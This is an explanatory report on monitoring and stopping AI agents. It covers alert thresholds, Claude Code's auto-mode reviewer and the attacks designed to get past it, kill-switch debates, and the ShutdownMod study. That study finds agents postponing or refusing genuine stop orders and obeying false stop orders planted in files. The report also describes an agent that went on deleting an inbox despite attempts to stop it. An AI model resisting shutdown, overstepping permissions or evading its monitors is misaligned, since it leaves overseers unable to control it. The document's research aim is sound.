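If operators can't review every alert, the system has to choose which ones to show them. Suppose the example operator has time for only 20 of the 49 alerts in a shift. Choosing 20 at random would include fewer than four real demands, while choosing the 20 with the highest scores would include about eight. In practice the system can't wait until the end of the shift to rank the alerts, so it would need a score threshold that produces about 20 per shift.

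Reviewing more alerts can increase misses, because reviewers also dismiss real alerts. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models security analysts who are right 90% of the time. As the share of alerts they can review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm probability after review falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but the miss probability rises from 2.9% to 11.5%. These results are calculated, not measured, and they depend on letting the system act on unreviewed alerts.

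A method called learning to defer also takes account of who is likely to be right. Let *h*(*x*) be the AI system's answer to case *x*, *m* the person's answer and *y* the correct one. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system passes the case to the person and 0 if it decides alone. The aim is to minimise the average of

(1 − *r*(*x*)) × [*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*] + *r*(*x*) × [*m* ≠ *y*]

where each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Each case therefore costs 1 if whoever decides it is wrong. The best rule is to defer when the person is more likely to be right than the system. Suppose the system is 70% likely to be right. It should defer to a person who is 90% likely to be right on that case, but not to one who is 60% likely to be. Chow's rule, which considers only the machine's confidence, would treat both situations the same way.

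This cost jumps between 0 and 1, so it is hard to train a model on it directly. In 2020 Mozannar and Sontag proposed a smoother substitute that leads to the same best rule given enough data, which an earlier substitute did not guarantee. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, describe why such methods are hard to use in practice. Most give both errors equal weight, and methods for teams usually need every reviewer's answer to every training case. They also set no limit on workload, so a reviewer who is best at everything gets every case.

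Alves and colleagues propose a method that needs only one reviewer's answer per past case. It uses these records to estimate how likely each person is to be right about a new case. It then assigns a batch of cases, such as a day's work, to minimize the expected cost without exceeding any person's limit.

They tested it on simulated bank account applications, 1.1% of which were fraudulent. Nine simulated analysts and a model shared the flagged applications in roughly equal numbers. In one central test, missing a fraud was about 18 times as costly as rejecting an honest customer. The table gives the cost per 100 flagged applications, with a missed fraud counting as 1.

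| Who decides | Cost of errors |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 4.58 |
| Random assignment to analysts and model | 4.0 |
| An earlier learning-to-defer method, adapted to the limits | 3.63 |
| The new method | 3.4 |

The new method reduced costs by an average of 8.4% over six combinations of costs and alert volumes. It was not clearly better than random assignment in one of the six combinations. The comparison uses total cost, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer missed frauds and how much from fewer rejected customers.

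The simulated analysts' error rates don't change with workload, but real analysts who get only hard cases may tire or lose confidence. Alves and colleagues warn that the best analysts might get the hardest cases and then look worse in performance reviews. They suggest sending every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and reveal changes in accuracy.

Most methods with workload limits learn from past records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that instead learns each reviewer's strengths as cases arrive, while keeping each reviewer within a long-run workload limit. This suits a team whose members or skills change, but to learn these strengths the system has to give people some cases they may get wrong.

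### Automated first review

An automatic reviewer can also handle most cases and pass only a few to a person. Claude Code's "auto mode", which Anthropic introduced as an alternative to constant permission prompts, works this way. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files and editing those inside the project, go ahead without review. A language model checks the rest in two stages. It first gives a quick yes-or-no answer, leaning towards blocking, and if it flags an action, it then reasons through the decision. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action.

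In March 2026 Anthropic published these error rates from its own tests:

| Test set | Fast filter only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 actions from employees' real use) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (52 real cases of the agent overstepping) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed (1,000 invented data leaks) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The measured miss probability is 17%, but with only 52 real cases, the true value could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might interpret "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

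When the system blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent tries another approach. The system stops the agent and hands over to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If no user is present, it ends the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to get 20 mistaken blocks. Three mistaken blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, but they could happen if the agent kept retrying similar harmless commands.

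This rule makes spurious handovers rare. But it triggers a handover only after repeated blocks, however severe any one action is, so a dangerous command that passes review never triggers one.

Later evidence from Anthropic mostly concerns misses. The check missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, designed to get past it, and 7% after improvements. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. A model graded these sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

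Outside tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic did, partly because file edits inside a project skip the check. When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the reviewer, 62.7% of their tasks with hidden damage ended in harm. Replacing the built-in check with Caper, with the same agent and reviewer model, reduced this to 6.9%. Neither test measures how often such cases arise in ordinary use, but both suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of danger.

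By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Better discrimination or a different threshold

An alert design that reduces one type of error but increases the other may only have moved the threshold, without improving discrimination. Tests of Caper on the tasks with hidden damage include both effects, because the researchers changed what the same reviewer could see.

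| What the reviewer saw | Tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Adding the conversation made the reviewer more cautious, which reduced harm but increased false alarms. Showing predicted effects reduced harm without changing false alarms, so it improved discrimination, though the reviewer still blocked most safe twins. Showing observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms because it gave the reviewer information that was missing from the command and conversation.

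Anthropic's second stage changes both the threshold for blocking an action and how well the system separates dangerous actions from harmless ones. With both stages, the system blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of dangerous ones, which is more than the fast filter misses alone. But if the fast filter alone had used a threshold that blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions, the bell-curve model predicts that it would have missed about 41% of dangerous ones. This estimate is rough because it combines different test sets, one of them very small.

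Graded alerts pass on more of the information the monitor already has, which can improve the operator's discrimination. Learning to defer can improve a team's discrimination by using what is known about each reviewer. Warning earlier with the same sensors, capping the number of alerts by score, and removing alarms that are usually but not always false are all threshold changes.

Changing the alert threshold can still reduce both missed and spurious handovers across the whole chain if operators are overloaded or have stopped believing the alerts. In the queueing example, a stricter threshold reduced both errors for the overloaded operator.

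## When should a system be stopped without asking a person first?

A system should stop without asking when a demand is likely, when a wrong stop does little harm, or when the operator probably won't answer correctly in time. Extending the earlier decision rule to three actions shows how these conditions interact.

### Continue, ask or stop

The earlier rule assumed an operator who never makes mistakes and a system that cannot stop by itself. Without those assumptions, suppose a miss costs 100 units, a wrong stop costs 10 and asking the operator costs 0.5. As in the event tree, the operator misses 20% of the demands they see and wrongly stops 5% of the sound runs. If *p* is the probability that a run is a demand, the expected costs are:

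continue: 100*p*

stop: 10(1 − *p*)

ask: 0.5 + 0.2 × 100*p* + 0.05 × 10(1 − *p*) = 1 + 19.5*p*

Asking has a lower expected loss than continuing when 100*p* exceeds 1 + 19.5*p*, so when *p* is above 1/80.5, or about 1.2%. It has a lower expected loss than stopping when 1 + 19.5*p* is less than 10 − 10*p*, so when *p* is below 9/29.5, or about 31%. The system should therefore ask when *p* is between 1.2% and 31%, and stop without asking when *p* is higher.

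Suppose the agent keeps running while the operator decides, and the delay raises the operator's miss rate to 60%. Asking then has an expected loss of 1 + 59.5*p*, and it is the best choice only when *p* is between about 2.5% and 13%. An average alert from the example monitor has an 18% chance of being real. The system should ask about such an alert if the operator responds quickly, but otherwise it should stop the run first.

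The next table shows the expected loss per shift for the example monitor. It assumes bell-curve scores and the best thresholds for each rule.

| Rule | Operator misses 20% | Operator misses 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about every alert | 322 | 683 |
| Stop on every alert | 323 | 323 |
| Ask or stop, depending on the probability | 217 | 299 |

Always asking and always stopping are equally good when the operator responds quickly, and combining them cuts the loss by a third. Always asking is by far the worst rule if the operator is slow to respond.

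Asking is never the best choice if the operator misses more than about 90% of demands. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands missed 86%. With that miss rate and the other figures unchanged, the range in which asking is best would shrink to about 7% to 9%.

These ranges depend on invented costs and a calibrated monitor. They also assume that the operator works at a fixed speed and is equally accurate at every probability, although borderline cases may be harder to judge. The thresholds for a prompt operator send the operator about 52 runs per shift. Handling them would take 520 minutes, but a shift has only 480, so the operator wouldn't stay prompt. The thresholds for a slow operator send only about 25 runs. Designers have to find a workload at which the operator is as fast as the calculation assumes.

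### Control that passes back and forth

The three-action rule makes one decision per run. Control of a car or drone may pass between a person and the machine many times, and each handover has its own cost. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models this as a series of steps at which a person and a machine try to minimise a shared cost.

Let *D* be the person's advantage: the expected future cost with the machine in control minus the expected future cost with the person in control. Taking over costs *h* in human attention, and an agreed handover costs a further *a* on the machine's side. If the person tries to take over without the machine's agreement, the attempt succeeds with probability *q*. Compared with having the person in control for free, the three options cost:

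leave the machine in control: *D*

attempt an override: *h* + (1 − *q*)*D*

agree on a handover: *h* + *a*

An override attempt is therefore better than leaving the machine in control when *D* exceeds *h*/*q*, and better than an agreed handover when *D* is below *a*/(1 − *q*). Both conditions can hold only if *q* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*). In one of the paper's examples, *h* is 0.35 and *a* is 0.2, so an override that works less than 64% of the time is never the best option. Once the person is in control, they hand control back only when the machine's advantage reaches *h* + *a*, so control doesn't switch at every small change.

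The published rule for unreliable overrides appears to contain an error. It leaves the machine in control until *D* reaches *h*/*q*, but an agreed handover is already better once *D* exceeds *h* + *a*. With the costs above and a *q* of 0.4, control would pass to the person when *D* reaches about 0.88 instead of 0.55, so some handovers would come too late.

The companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, uses the same formula but interprets *q* as the operator's propensity to override. Designers need a better mechanism if overrides fail, but may need a better alert if the operator rarely tries to override. The paper proposes estimating *q* from the share of past opportunities in which the operator took over. By that measure, an operator who kept interrupting a sound system would look more attentive than one who rightly left it alone for a month.

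Both papers test their rules only in simulation, with no human participants. In a lane-keeping example, the switching rule lowered a worst-case cost measure by 18.65% compared with leaving the machine in control throughout. Leaving the simulated person in control throughout lowered it by 17.64%, so switching added little. In a drone example, cost was 6% lower under the rule than under constant human control and 11% lower than under constant machine control. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its own results contradict. A simpler rule that called in the person whenever the drone strayed too far from its target did worst, probably because it switched at the wrong times. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest such rules switch unnecessarily, but this one switched about half as often as theirs.

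The models also assume that everyone knows the future costs. They show when a change of control is worth its cost, but they don't give the probability of a miss or a false alarm because they include no monitor that could misjudge the situation.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an older model of this kind that people used in their daily work. The system, Electric Elves, scheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California over six months. It weighed who would make the better decision, how likely a person was to answer by a given time, and how much harm waiting would do. It could also allow more time for an answer, for instance by postponing a meeting. An earlier version had wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when it got no answer in time, which showed the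 developers why this option was useful.

### Whether stopping is safe

The three-action rule sets the loss from a wrong stop at 10, but the actual loss varies enormously between systems. The table shows how the ranges change with this loss when the operator's error rates stay at their original values.

| Cost of a wrong stop | Continue | Ask | Stop without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.7% | 0.7% to 2.1% | Above 2.1% |
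| 10 | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 31% | Above 31% |
| 100 | Below 6.5% | 6.5% to 82% | Above 82% |

If stopping wrongly is as bad as failing to stop when necessary, the system should almost always ask a person first. Automatic shutdown is therefore easiest to justify for a machine with a known safe state, such as a factory robot that can lock its joints with nobody nearby. Even a well-understood safe state can depend on other equipment. At Fukushima in 2011, the operating reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, but their fuel still produced heat, and three of them melted down after the tsunami disabled their cooling.

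Critch and Krueger treat shutdown as a kind of handover, in which the system passes control safely to people or to another AI system, because just giving up control of a car or an aircraft can be dangerous. They suggest testing whether the system reaches "a state from which a human controller can proceed safely". In early tests, another AI system could stand in for the human controller.

A software agent may have no such state in the middle of a task. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then stops before recording the payment. The books are now wrong, and a restarted agent might pay again. Databases avoid this problem within their own records by grouping linked changes so that either all or none of them happen, but they can't reverse a bank transfer or an email. Designers can divide the agent's work into steps, prepare a way to reverse each one where possible, and let the agent stop only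 between steps. The agent then takes longer to stop, and it still has to stop within the deadline.

Stopping an agent also affects anything that depends on it. If it supplies delivery addresses to a warehouse, stopping it halts the lorries too. In a more serious example from Critch and Krueger, a powerful AI system manages a city's electrical grid, and many people could suffer or die if it shut down on one person's order. The same objection applies to shutting it down on the signal of a single automatic monitor. The people taking over may also need to coordinate. Critch and Krueger note that a method for handing a car to one driver might not work for handing an air traffic system to a team of controllers.

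### Partial stops

A partial stop can prevent the most serious harm while causing less disruption than a full shutdown. Each type leaves some risks in place.

| Partial stop | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent down | Rapid damage | The same damage, more slowly |
| Revoke a permission | One type of action, such as deleting files | Harm through the remaining permissions; unfinished work |
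| Pause the agent | New actions | Commands already sent still run; files stay locked and deadlines pass |
| Isolate it from the network | Contact with outside systems | Damage inside the isolated area; failures in services that depend on the agent |
| End one run | Further actions by that run | The same fault in other runs |

A pause is particularly useful while the operator is deciding. In the example with the slow operator, delay raises the share of missed demands from 20% to 60%. A pause that prevents this increase reduces the expected loss by 40*p* units, where *p* is the probability that the run is a demand. If that probability is 5%, pausing is worthwhile when the pause itself adds a loss of less than 2 units. The example specification already includes such a pause.

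A partial stop is better than asking only if it prevents most of the harm. Suppose a wrong partial stop causes a loss of only 1 unit. Asking the prompt operator is then better whenever the partial stop lets through more than about a fifth of the harm, however likely the demand is.

In *License to Kill*, the market-research firm ABI Research criticises OpenAI for taking too narrow a measure of this kind. It says OpenAI revoked privileges and patched weaknesses but let training continue, which was not enough to defend against further breaches. Whether a full halt would have been justified depends on how likely another breach seemed at the time, which ABI Research does not discuss.

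### The debate over kill switches

The Hugging Face break-in turned these design questions into a public debate about "kill switches", mechanisms for shutting down AI systems quickly. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that no single button can do this, because powerful systems run on many computers at once. Companies are instead experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they use.

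The main argument for automatic shutdown is speed. Critch and Krueger quote the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people and machines work on such different time scales that they are hard to combine. In 2012, a fault in trading software at the American firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock markets in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the markets opened, and nobody acted on them. An automatic limit on the firm's total exposure could have stopped the orders much sooner, although Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had already bought.

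Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has also called for faster intervention. It published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents of unsanctioned behaviour by AI models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's report on the advice says organisations should be able to "pull the plug" rapidly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC told UK Defence Journal that detection after an incident isn't enough and that these systems need real-time oversight. None of this requires a machine to decide when to stop an agent, and the NCSC also recommends human oversight. Its earlier guidance, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, says an agent isn't ready for deployment if its owner cannot understand, monitor or contain its actions.

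OpenAI told US lawmakers in September 2026 that it was working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for lesser ones, according to a reply quoted by the blogger Alex Goryachev (2026). Automatic shutdown would remove the delay between an alert and a decision, but it would not have prevented the July break-in by itself, because the relevant monitors were not running on those evaluations. Goryachev points out that a private company would decide when its own system shuts down automatically, on a timetable it controls.

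The main argument against automatic shutdown is disruption, which grows with the number of people who depend on the system. Suppose a monitor checks an AI service once an hour, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each time. If every alarm shut down the whole service, false alarms would cause about nine outages a year for all its customers. Stopping a single agent that often might not disrupt anyone.

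Automatic stops can make an emergency worse. In January 2016, China introduced a "circuit breaker" that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them on two of its first four trading days, apparently because investors rushed to sell before the limit took effect. The regulator then suspended it, saying it had done more harm than good. If an AI service were shut down, its users could all move to another service at once and overload it, although AI services have no direct equivalent of panic selling.

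An attacker can use a kill switch to shut down the services it controls, either by triggering it directly or by feeding its monitor false evidence. Requiring a second person's approval reduces this risk but delays necessary shutdowns.

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear how much would be stopped. The speed argument is strong for a single agent that is deleting files, because more files may be lost during the wait and a mistaken stop affects little. When a model supports hospitals or payment systems, the disruption argument is strong, and the three-action rule favours narrow automatic measures first, with people deciding on a full shutdown. The exception is a threat so severe and fast that even a small probability of it outweighs the disruption. People disagree about how likely such threats are, and the cost rule doesn't provide that probability.

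### Whether the order takes effect

An order to stop helps only if the system then stops. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, describes a case in which an AI agent used by Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's AI laboratory, began deleting her email inbox and continued despite repeated attempts to stop it. By her account, she had to run to her computer to shut it down.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents obey orders to stop. They took records of agents at work, cut each one off partway and inserted a request to stop. The requests gave different reasons, such as a cancelled task, an emergency elsewhere or a nearly exhausted budget. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. Each of seven models faced six requests at each of ten points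 in 150 tasks or recorded sessions, for a planned total of 63,000 tests.

The table shows how often each model failed to give a valid stop response to a genuine request.

| Model | Fixing software bugs | Command-line tasks | Real developers' sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6% | 26.1% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4% | 28.5% | 2.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Fable 5 | 2.9% | 6.1% | 0.1% |
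| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Biyani and colleagues emphasise a narrower measure that counts only agents that postponed, refused or went on working. By that measure, the overall rates were 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4%. The remaining failures were replies that contained neither a valid decision nor further work. For example, Fable 5 never refused or went on working in the command-line tasks, so its 6.1% failure rate there came entirely from such replies. A more forgiving interface might have accepted some of them as agreement to stop.

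Agents sometimes disobeyed a request even after verifying its signature. In the developers' sessions, 61% of the cases in which agents postponed, refused or carried on came after a successful check. Some agents said that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Obedience also depended on the request's wording. In command-line tasks, Qwen disobeyed 27% of requests that cited an emergency elsewhere but only 2% of those that said the task had been cancelled, so designers should test the exact message they plan to send.

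The study also measured spurious shutdowns. In a version without signatures, the researchers hid a false stop order in files and query results that the agent read during command-line tasks, and they counted obeying it as an error. The next table compares these results with those for genuine requests in the same version, counting only agents that postponed, refused or carried on.

| Model | Genuine requests disobeyed | False requests obeyed |
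|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Models that readily obeyed genuine requests also tended to obey false ones, the same trade-off as with a monitor's threshold. The comparison isn't exact, because the false requests all used the wording that agents disobeyed least often when the request was genuine, while the genuine requests used all six wordings. With only 32 false requests per model, Qwen's zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

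A signature should reduce both errors, because it gives the agent evidence that the message alone lacks. With signatures available, disobedience in command-line tasks fell from 23% to zero for Fable 5 and from 47.5% to 11.7% for Qwen, but rose slightly for DeepSeek, from 6.7% to 8.5%. Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the test of false requests with signatures, so the study shows only the effect on misses.

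The tests also did not include a real shutdown. The researchers blocked the agents' commands, recorded only their replies, and tested only software work. An agent that persuaded its operator never to send a stop request would count as fully obedient in these tests.

If a shutdown depends on the agent's cooperation, the agent's failures to stop add to the failures of the monitor and operator. The example chain misses 28% of demands when the shutdown mechanism always works. If the agent stopped 90.3% of the time, the average for command-line tasks, the chain would miss about 35%.

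Designers can avoid relying on an agent's cooperation by putting the stop mechanism outside the agent. Operating systems usually ask a program to close, then end it by force if it doesn't. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, allows 30 seconds between the two by default. An agent could use that time to finish or reverse a payment, but it would be stopped whether or not it cooperated. The forced stop also has to cut off the agent's access to other systems. Some digital access passes remain valid until they expire, often after about an hour, even if someone has closed the account. Following the NCSC's advice to give agents access for the shortest time necessary therefore also makes them easier to stop.

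### Stand-down drills

An organisation can find out whether its shutdown works by practising it. In a stand-down drill, the staff who would respond to an emergency order a working AI system to stop, using the same equipment they would use then. They time each stage and check from outside the system that its programs have ended and its access no longer works. They then look for half-finished transactions and failures in other services, and practise restarting. An announced drill mainly tests the mechanism, while an unannounced one also tests whether the operator notices the order and knows what to do.

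Regular drills reduce how long a broken shutdown mechanism can go unnoticed. By the earlier formula for hidden failures, a mechanism with a 5% chance per year of breaking without any sign will be out of action about 2.5% of the time with annual drills and 0.6% with quarterly ones. This assumes that drills reveal every fault and that staff repair it at once.

Each drill is also a deliberate spurious shutdown, so organisations have a reason to keep it small. Process plants sometimes test an emergency valve by moving it only part of the way, which shows that it isn't stuck but doesn't stop production. Similarly, a company could stop one copy of an agent while others continue. Netflix used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, so that engineers would build services that could survive losing them. But a partial drill can miss faults that appear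 only in a full shutdown, such as a backup service that can't handle all the traffic.

Critch and Krueger suggest a different reason to hold drills for handovers from AI to people. They suggest that taking part could give people paid work and keep them mentally active as machines take over more tasks. Drills could also preserve the skills operators need when they have to do the work themselves.

A drill on a healthy agent can't show how a malfunctioning one would respond, and an agent might behave differently if it recognised the drill. In *ShutdownMod*, two other AI models rated how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The ratings averaged 0.79 for the developers' sessions and at least 0.95 for the two sets of standard tasks, which suggests that a drill during ordinary work would be harder to recognise. Recognition matters less for a forced stop, because the agent doesn't help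 carry it out.

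## How can the two error rates be measured in a deployed system?

Measuring either error rate requires knowing which cases were demands, and in a deployed system people often can't tell. If an operator stops a run, nobody sees what it would have done. If a run that was a demand goes ahead and does no visible harm, it looks like a sound run.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In the earlier event tree, the example operator stops about nine runs per shift, of which seven are demands and two are sound. Nearly three other demands go ahead. Suppose the company counts every stopped run as a demand, and every other run as sound unless it causes visible harm. If one missed demand in four does such harm, the company's log gives these figures:

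| Per shift | True value | Value from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | 10 | 9.9 |
| Missed demands | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Miss probability | 28% | 7% |
| Spurious shutdowns | 2 | 0 |
| False alerts | about 40 | about 39 |

The measured miss probability is a quarter of the true one, because most misses leave no trace. The company records no spurious shutdowns because it assumes that every stop was justified. If it counted a stop as justified only after finding proof of danger, it could record up to nine. The number of false alerts is almost right, but only because sound runs are so common that a few wrong labels barely change it.

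Counting interventions doesn't solve the problem. With base rate *b*, miss probability *m* and false-alarm probability *f*, the share of cases with an alert is

*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*

Many combinations of the three give the same number of alerts. The example monitor raises 49 alerts per shift, but a device that flagged 2.45% of runs at random would raise as many and miss almost 98% of demands. If the number of alerts halved, the agent might have improved or the monitor might have got worse.

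### Disengagements in automated driving

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually need a safety driver who can take over. In California they must also report "disengagements", times when control passes from the car to that driver. Disengagements are far more common than serious accidents, so several studies have tracked them as a sign of progress.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Some drivers raise the count by taking over unnecessarily, because they doubt that the car can handle unfamiliar traffic or because the ride is uncomfortable. The count also leaves out cases where a takeover was needed but neither the car nor the driver noticed the danger, and luck prevented an accident. The BATON recordings of ordinary driving have the same weakness.

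The driver's errors also change as the car improves, because a driver who trusts the car may watch it less closely. Suppose a car produces 100 demands per million miles, and its driver handles 90 of them and takes over needlessly 60 times. After an update, the car produces 50 demands, and the driver handles 30 of them and takes over needlessly 20 times. Disengagements fall from 150 to 50, but missed demands double from 10 to 20. If regulators judged a company by its disengagements, the company would also have a reason to discourage drivers from taking over.

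Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted statistical models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and found that the forecasts could help in planning further tests. But a falling trend doesn't show that the latest version of the car is safe. A bad update could sharply increase dangerous failures, and the forecast would not change until the next failure occurred.

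### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Counting accidents avoids these problems, but accidents are so rare that this method requires a huge amount of driving. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, found that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as those drivers.

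A company may have evidence besides road tests, such as engineers' thorough checks of a simple backup system. Bayesian statistics can combine the two, but it normally requires assigning a probability to every possible fatality rate before testing starts. Few people can justify so much detail, and when tests produce no fatalities, the unjustified details can strongly affect the result.

The conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues requires much less input. The company states a goal, such as a fatality rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and how confident it is that the car already meets it. It also states the lowest rate that is physically plausible, since a tyre can fail even on a perfect car. Many sets of prior probabilities fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after testing.

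If there are no fatalities, that worst case has only two possibilities: the car just meets the goal, or it is very slightly worse than the rate the company wants to claim. A much worse car would be easier to rule out because it would probably have had a fatality during the test. Let *g* be the goal, *θ* the company's prior confidence in it, *r* the claimed rate and *n* the number of miles. The confidence that the car's rate is no higher than *r* is then at least

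*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *r*)ⁿ]

With a prior confidence of 90%, the odds that the car meets its goal are 9 to 1 before testing. A claim with 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test has to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the prior confidence is only 10%, the test has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

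The saving comes from the prior confidence, so the company must be able to defend that confidence. Even then, no amount of driving without a fatality can support a claim of a fatality rate below the goal. After one fatality, the method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a claim of about 0.4 fatalities per 100 million miles, while the classical method requires about 240 million.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a new version of a car whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the company were certain the new version was no worse, it would need no further miles. If it were 99% confident, it would need about 19 million more, and if it were 80% confident, about 170 million. This last figure exceeds the 69 million needed for the first version because the company had strong direct evidence that the first version met the goal, but has only a comparison for the second.

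Later work has examined the assumptions behind such claims. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculated how much confidence in the next stage of operation a cautious, limited deployment can justify. Salako and Zhao (2023) found that treating tests as independent can make conclusions far too optimistic, and derived limits that allow for doubt about independence.

### Benefit, remaining hazard and lost availability

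A missed handover can be harmless or fatal, so error rates alone don't show how much a monitor helps. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that use one score for safety, S, and another for progress on the task, M:

Safety Gain = S with the monitor − S without it

Residual Hazard = S with error-free perception − S with the monitor

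Availability Cost = M without the monitor − M with it

Each is an average over the test cases. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the hazard the system would have without a monitor.

In the simplest version, every missed demand loses one point of safety and every false alarm loses one point of progress. The example monitor then has a Safety Gain of 0.0045, a Residual Hazard of 0.0005 and an Availability Cost of 0.0199 per run. Dividing the Safety Gain and Residual Hazard by the share of runs that are demands gives the 90% caught and 10% missed. Dividing the Availability Cost by the share of sound runs gives the false-alarm probability of 2%.

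The measures are more useful when they reflect what happens to the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake when a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the simulation 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. A monitor checked for poor image contrast and implausible detections, and stopped the car when it found either. The researchers scored the monitor in two ways.

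| Scoring | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors and rarely interfered when measured by the first method, but by the second it prevented only half of the collisions and cut driving time by 80%. A single alarm ended the car's journey in this simulation, so even a low false-alarm rate per image could stop most journeys early. A car that could resume driving after an alarm would lose less time.

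Unneeded interventions can also reduce safety. In another test, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone. If it rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good site could therefore make the landing more dangerous, and in some cases the Safety Gain was negative.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) later used the measures to compare monitors for driving perception. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applied them to a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They scored each image separately, so their results could have the same weakness as the first row of the table.

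### When a correct alarm is not worth acting on

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) recovered many of the missing outcomes by restarting simulated robots from the same moment with different interventions. Two AI models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, controlled a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. The object-handling tasks came from the LIBERO-Spatial test set and a harder version, LIBERO-Plus, which adds disturbances such as sensor noise. The researchers recorded 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed, and restarted them from saved points 128,340 times.

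The researchers compared three responses to an alarm: the robot could carry on, perform a scripted recovery (pausing and pulling back before trying again), or stop and start a new attempt. They simulated the first two and calculated the cost of the third.

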